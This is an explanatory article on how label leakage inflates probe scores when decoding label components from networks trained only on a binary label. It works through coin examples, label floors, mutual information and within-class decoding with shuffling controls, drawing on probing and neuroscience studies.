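# Label leakage when decoding components from networks trained on a binary label

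## What a probe on a label-only network is meant to show

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network carries in its activations, the numbers its layers compute. A researcher runs examples through a trained network, records the activations at one layer, and fits a much simpler model, called a probe, to predict some property of each example from those activations. Label leakage is a problem that arises when the network was trained on a yes/no label and the property is one of the attributes that determine that label. Knowing the label narrows down the attribute, so a probe can predict the attribute fairly well even if the network encodes only the label.

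Suppose each photograph in a large set shows two coins side by side. The component A is whether the left coin shows heads, and the component B is whether the right one does. Each coin shows heads half the time, independently of the other, and both faces are plainly visible. The label Y is "A and B", which is yes when both coins show heads and no otherwise. A label-only network learns from the photographs paired with Y and never receives A or B as a target. It may learn to predict Y perfectly. To find out whether it does so by working out what each coin shows, researchers usually start by probing its activations for A.

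### Fitting and scoring a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers read at many places at once. Theirs were linear, and most later ones are too. For a two-valued component such as A, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w a list of weights, b an offset, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as the probability of heads. Fitting adjusts w and b until these probabilities agree with the true values of A as closely as possible. The network itself stays frozen throughout.

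The researcher fits the probe on some of the examples and scores it on held-out ones, because a layer may have thousands of activations, and a probe with thousands of weights can memorise the examples it was fitted on. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe that merely overfits gives a meaningless measurement.

Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* points out that a probe's score depends on the network, the network's training data, the probe, and the probing set, meaning the examples used to fit and score the probe. The probing set may contain the four combinations of heads and tails in different proportions from the training photographs, and changing these proportions can change the score even if the network stays the same.

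### Why researchers compare two networks

If the probe for A gets 80% of the held-out photographs right, we need a comparison to judge whether that score is high. Belinkov raised the same difficulty with a made-up score of 87.8 and described how researchers have compared probe scores with baselines below and "skylines" above. One such skyline is a dedicated model trained to predict the property directly. A component-trained network is a skyline of this kind. It has the same design as the label-only network and learns from the same photographs, but its targets are A and B.

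The probe is needed because a network can get a label right without the features its designers had in mind. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on pictures in which shape and colour each predicted the label perfectly. In AlexNet, an older image-recognition design, colour became almost perfectly decodable, while shape became less decodable from some layers than it had been before training. In a separate experiment, they trained a small non-visual network on data with two useful features, one that was hard to compute and matched the label 90% of the time, and another that was easy to compute and matched it 80% of the time. The network relied on the easy one. With the coins, a network could answer every question correctly by using the number of heads in the picture, without representing which coin is which.

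So the comparison seems to offer a simple test. If A can be decoded from the label-only network nearly as well as from the component-trained one, the label-only network has learned the underlying features. If the decoding score is near the bottom of the scale, the network has found a shortcut.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, ran a careful version of this test on strings of nested brackets of two types. Jiang trained some small networks to predict the type of the innermost open bracket and others to predict how many brackets were open (the depth), then probed both groups for the bracket type. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, a probe on the second-to-last layer scored 0.961 when the network was trained on type and 0.543 when it was trained on depth, compared with 0.500 for guessing. The gap did not reappear in networks with 1.4 billion parameters, and Jiang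 limits the claim to the small ones.

The small-network result is easy to interpret because Jiang matched the probing examples on their bracket counts. These counts fix the depth, so knowing the depth did not help in guessing the type, and the baseline accuracy was 0.500. When the label is "A and B", no probing set that contains both labels can be matched this way, because the label depends on the component.

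### What people take a high score to support

Belinkov found that researchers had read good probing scores as evidence of the quality of a representation, of the readability or extractability of some information, and now and then of how the network does its task, often without defining the words. For a component of a label, it helps to keep three claims apart:

- The activations predict A better than guessing does.
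- The activations distinguish values of A that the label does not. A photograph with heads on the left and tails on the right has the same label as one with two tails. The claim is that these photographs produce different activations, and that the difference goes with the left coin.
- The network uses A, so that its answer depends on whatever the probe is reading.

A probe score directly measures only predictability. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list establishing that information is present as a proper use of probing. The improper uses they list include concluding that the network uses the information, and concluding from a low score that the information is absent, since the probe may be too weak to find it.

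*Conditional probing* (2021) describes a way to measure how much information activations add to a baseline. The researcher fits one probe on the baseline alone, with zeros in place of the activations, and another on the baseline and the activations together. The second probe's improvement over the first is the new information. In the coin example, the baseline would be the label Y, so the improvement would measure what the activations add to the label.

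Even a clear improvement would not show where the extra information came from. Both coins are visible in the photograph, and a layer can pass on much of its input without having learned to. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that networks with random weights already make broad families of input properties linearly readable. Hermann and Lampinen found that colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. If a label-only network contains some information about the left coin, training may have put it there or may only have failed to remove it.

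Testing whether a network uses the decoded information requires an intervention on the network. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) decoded nesting depth with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth, yet deleting the directions the probe had found did not hurt the networks' performance on the harder versions of the task. This is weaker evidence of disuse than it appears, because in Jiang's experiments a probe refitted after a broadly similar deletion recovered its original accuracy, so the information was still there. But the result does show that the probe score alone was little evidence of use. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) treats recoverability by a probe as one of five separate achievements, alongside computation, access, preservation and reliable prediction.

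### The measures

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe gets right, so 90 out of 100 is an accuracy of 0.90. It makes a probe look better than it is when one answer is much more common than the other. For Y, always answering "no" gives an accuracy of 0.75, because "no" is correct for three quarters of the photographs.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this. It measures accuracy separately on the examples with each true value, then averages the results. A probe that always answers "no" gets every true "no" right and every true "yes" wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) scores its probes this way. Accuracy and balanced accuracy differed by up to 0.55 when Jiang had networks count open brackets in real Python code, where shallow nesting is far more common than deep nesting.

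AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) uses the probe's scores rather than its final classifications. It is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random photograph with heads on the left than to a random one with tails on the left, counting a tie as half. If the probe orders nine out of ten such pairs correctly, the AUC is 0.90. A probe that cannot tell the two kinds of photograph apart gets 0.50.

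The remaining two measures come from information theory and describe variables, with no particular probe in mind. Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable before one has looked, in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

summed over the possible values, where p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The label Y has less, about 0.81 bits, because "no" is the safe bet. Alain and Bengio gave the example of a network that detects lions in pictures of the savannah: however rich the picture, the answer it has to find amounts to one bit at most.

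Mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero between A and B because the coins are independent. It is about 0.31 bits between A and Y, so the label alone removes nearly a third of the uncertainty about the left coin. Belinkov notes that one can view fitting a probe as estimating the mutual information between the activations and the property.

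The data processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio invoke, also sets an upper limit. A layer can't hold more information about A than the photograph did, and the photograph held the full bit. A layer from which Y can be read without error therefore carries between 0.31 bits and 1 bit of information about A, and the dispute over what a label-only network represents is about where in that range it falls. Bits don't measure how easily information can be read, though. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion next to the raw code of the image file. The code contains at least as much information as the picture, but a person can recognize the lion only in the picture. Similarly, a linear probe detects only information that it can read linearly.

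### One bit, and a score of 75%

Suppose the last hidden layer of a label-only network holds only the label, as a single number that is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Any two photographs with the same label then produce identical activations there, so the layer contains no information about the left coin beyond what Y implies. A probe for A will still be right on 75% of held-out photographs, because a yes always means heads on the left and a no means tails two times in three. Balanced accuracy and AUC are also 0.75. The probe's success comes entirely from the label, but a researcher who compares it with the 50% of a coin toss, and with a component-trained network at or near 100%, would conclude that the network has gone about half of the way towards representing A.

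The control task, the standard safeguard against misleading probe scores, does not catch label leakage. In a control task, a researcher fits the same probe to randomised values and reports selectivity, the real score minus the control score. Barez and colleagues recommend this as a routine check, and it works well against probes that memorise. On the one-number layer, however, a probe fitted to shuffled values of A would score about 50%, giving a seemingly good selectivity of 25 points. Shuffling A across all the photographs breaks all of its links, including the one with the label, so selectivity still includes the accuracy that comes from the label.

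A useful control has to preserve that link. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes such a control for a different nuisance variable, position in the chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether a hidden state taken from the chain will lead to a right answer, and states from early in the chain succeed more often than later ones. One control therefore shuffles outcomes only among states at the same position. The control score then includes whatever position alone can predict, and subtracting it from the probe's score removes that contribution.

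The problem also arises in real networks. In another test, Jiang trained networks only on a coarse label that sorted four bracket types into two classes, then probed them for the exact type. The best layer reached 0.591 in the transformer and 0.506 in Mamba, a rival design that carries a running state along the sequence. Both scores are well above the chance level of 0.251, and Jiang concluded that training on the coarse label "preserves much of the fine distinction anyway". But someone who knew only the coarse label could name the exact type about half the time, because guessing one type for each class would be right for two of the four almost equally common types. The transformer beats that 0.50 baseline by about nine points and Mamba by less than one.

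## How the label alone makes a component predictable

The 75% for the left coin and the 50% for Jiang's brackets are both label floors. The label floor is the best possible score for predicting a component from the label alone on a given probing set. Calculating it requires only a table of counts.

For accuracy, sort the examples by label and, for each label value, always guess the value of A that is most common there. The share of correct guesses is

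floor = Σ_y max_a P(A = a, Y = y),

where P(A = a, Y = y) is the share of the probing set that has component value a and label value y. No other rule based only on Y can do better, because any such rule has to give the same answer for every example with the same label.

In bits, the floor is the mutual information between A and Y. By the formula in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), this is

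I(A; Y) = H(A) − H(A | Y),

where H(A | Y) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once Y is known.

If Y is perfectly readable from a layer, a well-fitted probe for A on that layer should score at least the floor, whatever else the layer contains. A network that sometimes gets the label wrong leaks less about A. If random errors flip one in ten of its answers about the coins, a guess at A based on those answers is right 70% of the time instead of 75%.

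### Five worked cases

In the first four cases below, the components are fair, independent bits, like the coins.

When the label is the **AND of two** coins, the floor is the 0.75 found earlier: 1/4 from guessing heads on a yes, plus 2/4 from guessing tails on a no. The left coin starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. A yes leaves none. A no, which happens three quarters of the time, leaves heads-to-tails odds of one to two, or 0.918 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.689 bits, so the label removes 0.311 bits.

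With an AND of three fair bits, the label is yes for one combination in eight. Among the seven combinations with the label no, A is 1 in three and 0 in four. The best guess of A from the label is therefore right for 1 + 4 = 5 of the eight combinations, an accuracy of 0.625. The average uncertainty left about A is 7/8 × 0.985 = 0.862 bits, so the label removes 0.138 bits. In general, an AND of k fair bits has a floor of 1/2 + 1/2^k, which falls below 0.51 at seven bits.

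**Majority of three.** The label is yes when at least two of the three bits are 1. A is 1 in three of the four combinations labeled yes and 0 in three of the four labeled no, so the floor is again 0.75. The label gives only 0.189 bits of information about A, though, because either label leaves odds of three to one, whereas a yes in the two-bit AND guarantees that A is 1.

An **XOR** label is yes when exactly one of two bits, A and B, is 1. A is 1 in half of the yes combinations and half of the no combinations, so the label does not help predict A. The floor is therefore 0.5 accuracy and zero bits of information, even though the label depends on A so strongly that flipping A always flips it.

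**Four types in two pairs.** A takes four equally common values, and the label gives only which pair the value is in. As with Jiang's brackets, the floor is 0.50 against a chance level of 0.25. The label removes 1 of the 2 bits of uncertainty about A.

| Label | Best guess without the label | Label floor (accuracy) | Label floor (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.311 of 1 |
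| AND of three | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.138 of 1 |
| Majority of three | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.189 of 1 |
| XOR of two | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 of 1 |
| Four types in two equal pairs | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 of 2 |

In the first four rows, balanced accuracy and AUC have the same floors as accuracy, because A is evenly split and the label takes only two values.

### The floor belongs to the probing set

These numbers assume that every combination is equally common, but researchers often change the proportions. Only a quarter of the coin photographs are labeled yes, so a classifier could reach 75% accuracy by always outputting no. A researcher might balance the classes to prevent this.

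Suppose half of the photographs now show two heads, and the rest are split evenly among the other three combinations. The left coin shows heads in 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 of them, so the majority rate (the accuracy of always guessing the most common value) rises from 0.50 to 0.667. The label floor rises to 1/2 + 2/6 = 0.833. The uncertainty about the left coin is 0.918 bits, and knowing the label removes exactly half of it, 0.459 bits. The floor for balanced accuracy and AUC rises from 0.75 to 0.875.

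Meanwhile, the gap between the floor and the majority rate has narrowed from 25 percentage points to about 17. A researcher who reports accuracy above the majority rate would conclude that leakage had fallen, although measured in bits it has risen by nearly half. Balancing has also made the two coins dependent. The left coin now shows heads three times in four when the right coin shows heads, and one time in two when the right coin shows tails.

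XOR's floor of zero also depends on the coins being fair. If the left coin is fair but the right coin lands heads 70% of the time, then most photographs with exactly one head have it on the right. Guessing tails for the left coin when the label is yes, and heads when it is no, is right 70% of the time, and the label carries 0.119 bits about the left coin. Few attributes in real data are evenly split, so a researcher using XOR should still compute the floor.

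Choosing the right probing set can sometimes remove the leak for one component. With the majority of three, suppose half of the yes examples have A = 0 and B = C = 1, half of the no examples have A = 1 and B = C = 0, and the rest are spread evenly over the other combinations. A is then unrelated to the label, and its floor falls to 0.5, but the floors for B and C rise from 0.75 to 0.833.

### Why the usual baselines miss it

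The majority rate does not use the label, and shuffling the component's values breaks their link with the label, so neither baseline accounts for label leakage.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* includes a shuffled control for five language models. The control stayed near chance, and the real probes consistently beat it. This is good evidence that the probes had not fitted noise, but a probe that relied on a correlated label would also beat the control.

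*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control task to measure how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so a probe could only get these right by learning them word by word. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the neural network could have reached its score largely by memorising.

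So control tasks are useful for choosing a probe, but they miss label leakage for the same reason as shuffling does.

Selectivity may make a leaked score look better in the layers where leakage matters most. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy than its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), and suggested that probes can identify the word more easily from the first layer. By the same logic, control scores would be low in the last layers of a label-only network, which may have lost much of the input's detail but still carry the label. A component score that came entirely from the label would therefore look highly selective in those layers.

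The label itself is the baseline that catches the leak. Researchers can compute the floor from the counts, or fit a probe on Y alone and compare, as in *Conditional probing*. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) proposes working in the opposite direction, by reconstructing the activations from several properties at once and measuring how much each contributes, which controls for the correlations between them. Both methods require the researcher to know which other variable might be responsible, which is easy for a label-only network because the researcher chose the label.

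### Probing for a concept that the network did not use

The arithmetic shows how well a probe could predict a component from the label alone. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, tested whether probes actually use the label this way, using networks they had built not to use the probed concept.

Each of their datasets has a main-task label and a separate yes/no concept:

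- In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the task is to say whether the second sentence contradicts the first. The concept is whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "no" or "never".
- In Twitter-PAN16, the task is to detect whether a tweet mentions another user, and the concept is the author's gender.
- In Twitter-AAE, the task is the sentiment of a tweet, and the concept is the author's race, inferred from wording and location.
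- In Synthetic-Text, the task is to tell whether a string of ten words consists of number words. The concept is length, which they changed by adding the word "pad" ten times.

To get a "clean" network, one that did not use the concept, they trained it only on examples with a single value of that concept. For MultiNLI, for example, they kept only pairs without negation words. A feature that never varies can't help predict the label, so training does not favor using it.

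They then froze the clean network and fitted a linear probe for the concept on new datasets in which both values of the concept occurred. They varied κ, the share of examples on which the concept and the main-task label agree, using values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99. At κ = 0.5 the concept and the label are unrelated. Guessing the concept from the label is right whenever the two agree, so κ is the label floor if the two kinds of agreeing example are equally common and the two kinds of disagreeing example are too.

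At κ = 0.5 the probe was right about 50% of the time, so it did not detect the concept. Its accuracy rose with κ on both Synthetic-Text and MultiNLI. The paper reports the same pattern in related experiments on the two Twitter datasets, describing the accuracy there as "proportional to the value of κ". The network was the same at every level of κ, so the apparent evidence that it represented negation, gender or race changed only because the probing set did.

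They also checked what the probes relied on by scoring them on the examples where the concept and label disagree. A probe that uses the label instead of the concept should get these wrong. Reliance on the label increased with κ.

The argument depends heavily on the result at κ = 0.5, because training on one value of a concept does not guarantee that every trace of the concept is removed. The MultiNLI network started from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that may well have already represented negation. In the removal experiments on real text, Kumar and colleagues trained each probe for only one pass through the data, and a more thoroughly trained probe might have found more. But that would not explain why accuracy rose with κ, the finding that matters for label leakage.

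The correlation in their data came from how they sampled the examples, since their concepts were not components of the label, whereas in a label-only network it comes from the function f. This makes little difference for a probe. In the two-bit AND, A agrees with the label in three of the four combinations, so the fair coins correspond to κ = 0.75 and the balanced set to κ = 0.833. However, they could lower κ to 0.5 and see the effect disappear, which isn't possible with an AND as long as both labels are present.

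### Why a probe may use the label even when the component is there

Leakage can matter even when the layer encodes A clearly, because the probe may still use the label. Kumar and colleagues proved that this can happen in a setting they made as favourable to the probe as they could. The activations come in two separate blocks, one for the concept and one for the main task. A linear probe that uses only the concept block gets everything right, so using the main-task block can't improve accuracy.

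The argument concerns a max-margin probe. Many boundaries may separate the two concept values perfectly, and a max-margin probe uses the one farthest from the nearest examples. A logistic probe trained long enough on separable data tends towards the same boundary.

Start with the clean probe, w_p · z_p, where z_p is the concept block, and scale it so that the nearest examples on the correct side score 1. Now tilt it slightly towards the main-task block z_m:

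c(z) = α(w_p · z_p) + √(1 − α²) ‖w_p‖ (e · z_m),

where e is a direction of length 1 in the main-task block and α is a little below 1. The total length of the weights stays the same, so the scores of the two probes are directly comparable as distances.

Tilting reduces the concept block's contribution for the nearest examples from 1 to α. If the main-task block points in the right direction for those examples, it adds an amount proportional to √(1 − α²). For small tilts, the gain is much larger than the loss. At α = 0.99, the loss is 0.01, while √(1 − α²) is 0.14. Examples further from the boundary may lose more, but they started with more than the minimum margin. The tilted probe therefore has a wider margin, so a max-margin probe will give some weight to main-task features even though they do not improve its accuracy.

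The proof requires the main-task features to line up with the concept only on the examples nearest the boundary. For the left coin, photographs with heads on the left and tails on the right could break this condition, because guessing from the label gives the wrong answer there. If the left coin is especially clear in these photographs, they lie far from the boundary, and the probe will use the label. If even one of them is among the nearest examples, and the main-task block carries only the label, then tilting does not help and the probe does not use the label. (Kumar and colleagues show that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient when the concept occupies a single dimension.) So the proof does not show that every probe will use the label. It does suggest why stronger correlations are worse, since they make the disagreeing examples rarer and so make it less likely that one of them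 is near the boundary.

Their experiments support this. In a MultiNLI network that did encode negation, the probe's accuracy was about 94.5% at κ = 0.5 and rose by a few points as κ increased. The probe also relied more on the main-task features as κ increased, though still far less than in the clean network. Leakage can therefore inflate the score for a component that really is present.

### Interventions inherit the problem

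A leaky probe also spoils tests of whether the network uses the component, if those tests start from the direction the probe found. Kumar and colleagues applied null-space projection, which fits a linear probe for a concept, deletes the probe's direction from the activations, and repeats. This should do no harm in a clean network, but main-task accuracy on MultiNLI fell to random guessing at every κ except 0.5, and on the Twitter datasets it fell below 60%. The procedure deleted main-task features because the probes had relied on them. Amnesic probing treats such a drop as evidence that the network used the concept, so it would have given the wrong answer here.

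They also trained a network to hide a concept and found that the probe's accuracy stopped near the floor, κ, instead of falling to 50%. Even perfect removal would have left it there, because the main-task features remained. But they note that a score of κ does not prove that removal was perfect. In the coin example, the odds after a no favour tails by two to one, so a faint hint about the left coin that never shifts the odds by more than a factor of two would not change the best guess. Accuracy would stay at 75%, although AUC and mutual information would rise. A label-only network whose accuracy is at the floor may therefore still carry some information about the component beyond what the label gives.

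### What later work confirms

The largest models in Kumar and colleagues' 2022 experiments, BERT and RoBERTa, are small by current standards. The most direct follow-up, Klein's *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), uses two newer language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. It begins with a simple example comparing two scores, T and T + 0.5N, where T is a yes/no target and N is some other yes/no attribute, each coded as 0 or 1. Both scores rank every positive example above every negative one, so both have an AUC of 1, but the second also changes whenever N does.

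Klein fitted probes on data in which target and nuisance agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of examples, then edited the texts to change only the nuisance. In one test, the target was the sentiment of Amazon reviews and the nuisance was use of the first person, which is practically unrelated to sentiment in natural reviews. When the two agreed in 90% of the probe's training examples, adding or removing a first-person reference moved the typical sentiment score by 12 to 17% of the distance between negative and positive reviews. The figure was only 5 to 6% for negation, which does go with negative sentiment in natural reviews. So the dependence came from the probe's training data.

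When Klein removed the correlation from the training data, most of the systematic effect disappeared. The exception was a set of restaurant reviews, where the target was sentiment about the service and the nuisance was sentiment about the food. Edits to the food part still moved the service scores of some of the best probes by up to 28% of the distance between the classes. The two sentiments have similar directions in the activations, so a balanced probing set does not fully separate them.

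Klein did not repeat the test on a network built not to use the concept, and used language models to write or screen the edits. The study therefore gives stronger support for the claim that probes pick up whatever correlates with their target in the probing data than for the specific result on clean networks. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that linear probes for one numerical attribute also picked up others, roughly in line with the correlations among the attributes. Barez and colleagues warn of the same problem, giving the example of a part-of-speech probe that relies on word frequency.

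Klein's remedy was to fit the probe on data where the target and the nuisance are unrelated. In the coin example, that requires holding the label fixed. Kumar and colleagues similarly got a reference score for a clean probe by fitting it only on examples with the same main-task label.

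## Decoding a component inside one label class

Within-class decoding holds the label fixed by fitting and scoring the component probe only on examples that have the same label. In the coin example, the researcher excludes the photographs labeled yes and tests whether a probe can identify which of the others show heads on the left. If the layer holds nothing but the label, the remaining photographs all produce the same activations, and the probe cannot distinguish them.

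### Splitting the information into leakage and surviving signal

The justification comes from the chain rule for mutual information. Someone who learns the label first and the activations h second learns a total of

I(A; h, Y) = I(A; Y) + I(A; h | Y)

bits about the component. The last term is the information that the activations add for someone who already knows the label. Learning the two in the opposite order gives

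I(A; h, Y) = I(A; h) + I(A; Y | h).

The order can't change the total, so

I(A; h) = I(A; Y) + I(A; h | Y) − I(A; Y | h).

If the activations determine the label, then learning the label after the activations adds nothing. The last term is zero, which leaves

I(A; h) = I(A; Y) + I(A; h | Y).

The first term on the right is the leakage, or the label floor in bits. The second term is the surviving signal, which is the information the activations carry about A within each class, averaged over the classes by their share of examples. For the coins, 0.689 bits of uncertainty about the left coin remain once the label is known, so the surviving signal can be at most 0.689 bits. A layer that encodes both coins reaches this maximum, and its total is 0.311 + 0.689 = 1 bit. A layer that encodes only the label has 0.311 bits of leakage and no surviving signal.

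The longer formula is needed when the network does not encode the label perfectly. For example, a layer that holds only the network's answer, with one answer in ten flipped at random, carries about 0.15 bits about the left coin. Subtracting the floor of 0.31 bits gives −0.16 bits, but an amount of information cannot be negative. The longer formula adds back the 0.16 bits about the coin that the true label would provide beyond what the activations already reveal, so the surviving signal is zero.

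Since the missing term can't be negative, subtracting the floor never overstates the surviving signal in bits, but it can badly understate it. For example, a layer might hold a single number that is 1 when the left coin is heads and the right coin is tails, and 0 otherwise. This number carries 0.311 bits about the left coin, exactly as much as the label does, so the subtraction gives zero. But the number and the label together identify the left coin in every photograph, so the surviving signal is the full 0.689 bits.

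A researcher can also hold the network's answer fixed instead of the true label. If the layer determines that answer, the short formula is exact with the answer in place of Y. The choice matters when the network's mistakes depend on the component. If a network often wrongly answers yes when the left coin is heads and the right coin is tails, its mistakes carry information about the left coin. Splitting the photographs by the true label would count this information as surviving signal, while splitting them by the network's answer would not.

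### The procedure

1. Split the probing set by label, and drop any class in which the component never varies.
2. In each remaining class, fit the probe on most of the examples and score it on the rest. Repeat with different examples held out until every example has had its turn (cross-validation).
3. Score with AUC or balanced accuracy.
4. Combine the scores of the classes.
5. Shuffle the values of A within each class, repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and compare the real score with the shuffled ones.

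Plain accuracy is misleading in step 3 because splitting by label changes how common each component value is. Among the photographs labeled no, always answering "tails" is right 67% of the time, and a researcher expecting 50% from guessing would mistake this for a signal. Balanced accuracy and AUC avoid this problem.

Neuroscientists have used similar methods to separate variables that vary together in an experiment. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), the International Brain Laboratory recorded neurons in mice that turned a wheel in response to an image on the left or right. For its decoders of binary variables, the group required every training set to contain both values, and redrew the split when one was missing. Some scores still depended on the split, so the group averaged ten runs with different splits. A probe trained within one label class needs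 the same precautions if one component value is rare in that class.

To combine classes, the researcher can adapt the formula that the group used for single neurons:

AUC = Σ_y U_y / Σ_y (n₁,y × n₀,y).

Here n₁,y and n₀,y are the numbers of examples in class y with A = 1 and A = 0. U_y is the number of pairs in that class, each with one A = 1 example and one A = 0 example, that the probe orders correctly, counting ties as half. The result is the probability that the probe correctly orders a random pair with the same label. A class with 100 examples of each value contributes 10,000 pairs, while one with 10 of each contributes 100, so the result for each class is also worth reporting separately.

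It would be a mistake to pool the outputs of the separate probes and calculate a single AUC. For example, if the label is the majority of three bits, including A, and a layer holds only the label, the probe in the yes class outputs 0.75 for every example, because A is 1 in three quarters of them. The probe in the no class outputs 0.25. Each probe has an AUC of 0.5, but pooling their outputs gives 0.75, because the difference between the two constants reveals the label.

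Even a valid score above 0.5 does not prove that the network encodes A itself, because examples with the same label can differ in other features that correlate with A, such as the total number of heads.

### Shuffling within the class

Shuffling A among examples with the same label doesn't change how many examples have each combination of A and Y. This preserves the leak but breaks every other link between A and the activations. If n of N shuffles give a score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (1 + n)/(1 + N).

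*A prefrontal cortex map based on single-neuron activity* (2026) used 2,000 such shuffles, each within groups of trials matched on the other task variables. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (2025) describes shuffling classifiers' training labels 1,000 times, for example separately among correct and incorrect trials, and retraining the classifiers on the shuffled labels. A probe needs this retraining because some of the variation in its score comes from the fitting.

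The same shuffle also gives a baseline for an ordinary probe fitted on all the photographs, but the shuffled scores then centre on the label floor, 0.75 for the coins, instead of 0.5. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* makes this kind of comparison for classifiers that could detect a disease partly by recognising individual patients, who remained recognisable after the shuffle. A classifier based on voice recordings scored in the middle of the shuffled scores, so it had learned little about the disease itself. One based on finger tapping scored in the upper tail, so it had learned something beyond how to recognise patients.

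When the label is continuous, every example may have a different value, which leaves no groups with the same label to shuffle within. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* proposes estimating how one variable depends on the other, then drawing permutations that preserve this dependence. For a binary label, this amounts to shuffling within each class.

Small groups make false positives more likely, even with the right shuffle. The International Brain Laboratory warned that its combined score has a relatively high false-positive rate when each condition has few trials. It therefore counted a neuron as sensitive to a variable only if the neuron also passed a stricter test on all the trials together. That second test doesn't help in a label-only network, because a component can pass it just by encoding the label. The researcher instead needs more examples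 within the class or a stricter threshold for the within-class test.

### Fitting inside a class, or only scoring there

Fitting one probe for A on all the photographs and scoring it inside each class may seem simpler. Klein used a measure of this kind to check whether a probe for one attribute also tracked another, fitting the probe on examples of both target classes and then measuring how well its output ranked the nuisance attribute inside each class.

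If the layer encodes the label as one fixed value per class, this pooled probe can't use the label to rank examples inside a class. However, it was still trained on data in which the label helped predict the component. As the argument about max-margin probes showed, it may rely on the label even if the component is decodable from the layer. A low score inside the class may then mean only that the probe gave the component too little weight.

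The two methods can also give very different results. Suppose the label is the XOR of two coins, and a layer holds two numbers, the label and the right coin. The left coin is always the opposite of the right one in the yes class and the same as it in the no class. A probe fitted inside either class therefore predicts the left coin perfectly, with a negative weight on the right coin in the yes class and a positive weight in the no class. A linear probe fitted on both classes has to use a single weight on the right coin, and does no better than guessing.

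Good scores inside both classes are a stronger finding from a pooled probe than from probes fitted to each class separately, because the pooled probe has to use the same direction in the activations for both labels. If the pooled probe scores badly inside a class, a probe fitted to that class alone may still succeed.

Klein also tried choosing among equally accurate probes by this within-class measure, with mixed results. When the nuisance was negation in Amazon reviews, editing it shifted the chosen probes' outputs by 6 to 7% of the distance between the classes, compared with 4% for the default choice. Choosing by AUC on examples where target and nuisance disagreed worked better overall. That AUC can't be computed for the AND of two coins, because the left coin and the label disagree only when the left coin shows heads and the right shows tails, so there are no disagreeing photographs with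 tails on the left to rank against those with heads.

### The support condition

Within-class decoding works only if the component takes more than one value inside the class (the support condition). Under AND, every yes photograph shows heads on the left, so a probe can't learn to tell heads from tails on these photographs, and no score on them could show whether the network represents the left coin. Under OR, the no class can't be used for the same reason, because both coins always show tails.

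| Label | Share of yes examples with A = 1 | Share of no examples with A = 1 | Most that can survive (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two | all | 1/3 | 0.689 |
| AND of three | all | 3/7 | 0.862 |
| Majority of three | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.811 |
| XOR of two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The same limit applies in other fields. *Distinct calcium responses distinguish itch- and pain-associated neurons* (2026) shuffled the labels "itch" and "pain" among the neurons of each mouse. Mice with only one kind of neuron contributed nothing to this test, and a repeat of the test used only the 14 mice that had both kinds.

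A class can also meet the condition but have too few examples of one value for a reliable AUC. With 1,000 examples split evenly between A = 1 and A = 0, the AUC of an uninformative score has a standard deviation of about 0.02. If only five of the 1,000 have A = 1, the standard deviation is 0.13, and an AUC of 0.70 or higher occurs by chance about 6% of the time.

Changing the proportion of yes and no examples does not affect decoding within a label class. When half of the photographs showed two heads, the label floor rose from 0.75 to 0.833, but the left coin still showed heads in a third of the no photographs. Within-class accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC can therefore be compared across probing sets that differ only in how often each label occurs. The surviving signal in bits does change, because it is an average over all the examples.

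### Reweighting needs the same condition

Another way to remove the leak is to make A and Y uncorrelated in the probing set, then fit one probe on all of it. Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017), in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, weighted each brain scan by

P_wanted(c, y) / P_sample(c, y),

where c is the confound, y is the quantity to predict, and the two probabilities are how common that combination is in the population of interest and in the sample. For a label-only network, A and Y take the places of y and c.

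When the label Y is the majority of A, B and C, A matches Y in three quarters of the examples. Weighting the matching examples by 2/3 and the others by 2, in both fitting and scoring, gives all four combinations of A and Y equal total weight. Y then doesn't help predict A. The weighted proportions are the same as in the probing set described earlier, and so are the higher floors for B and C.

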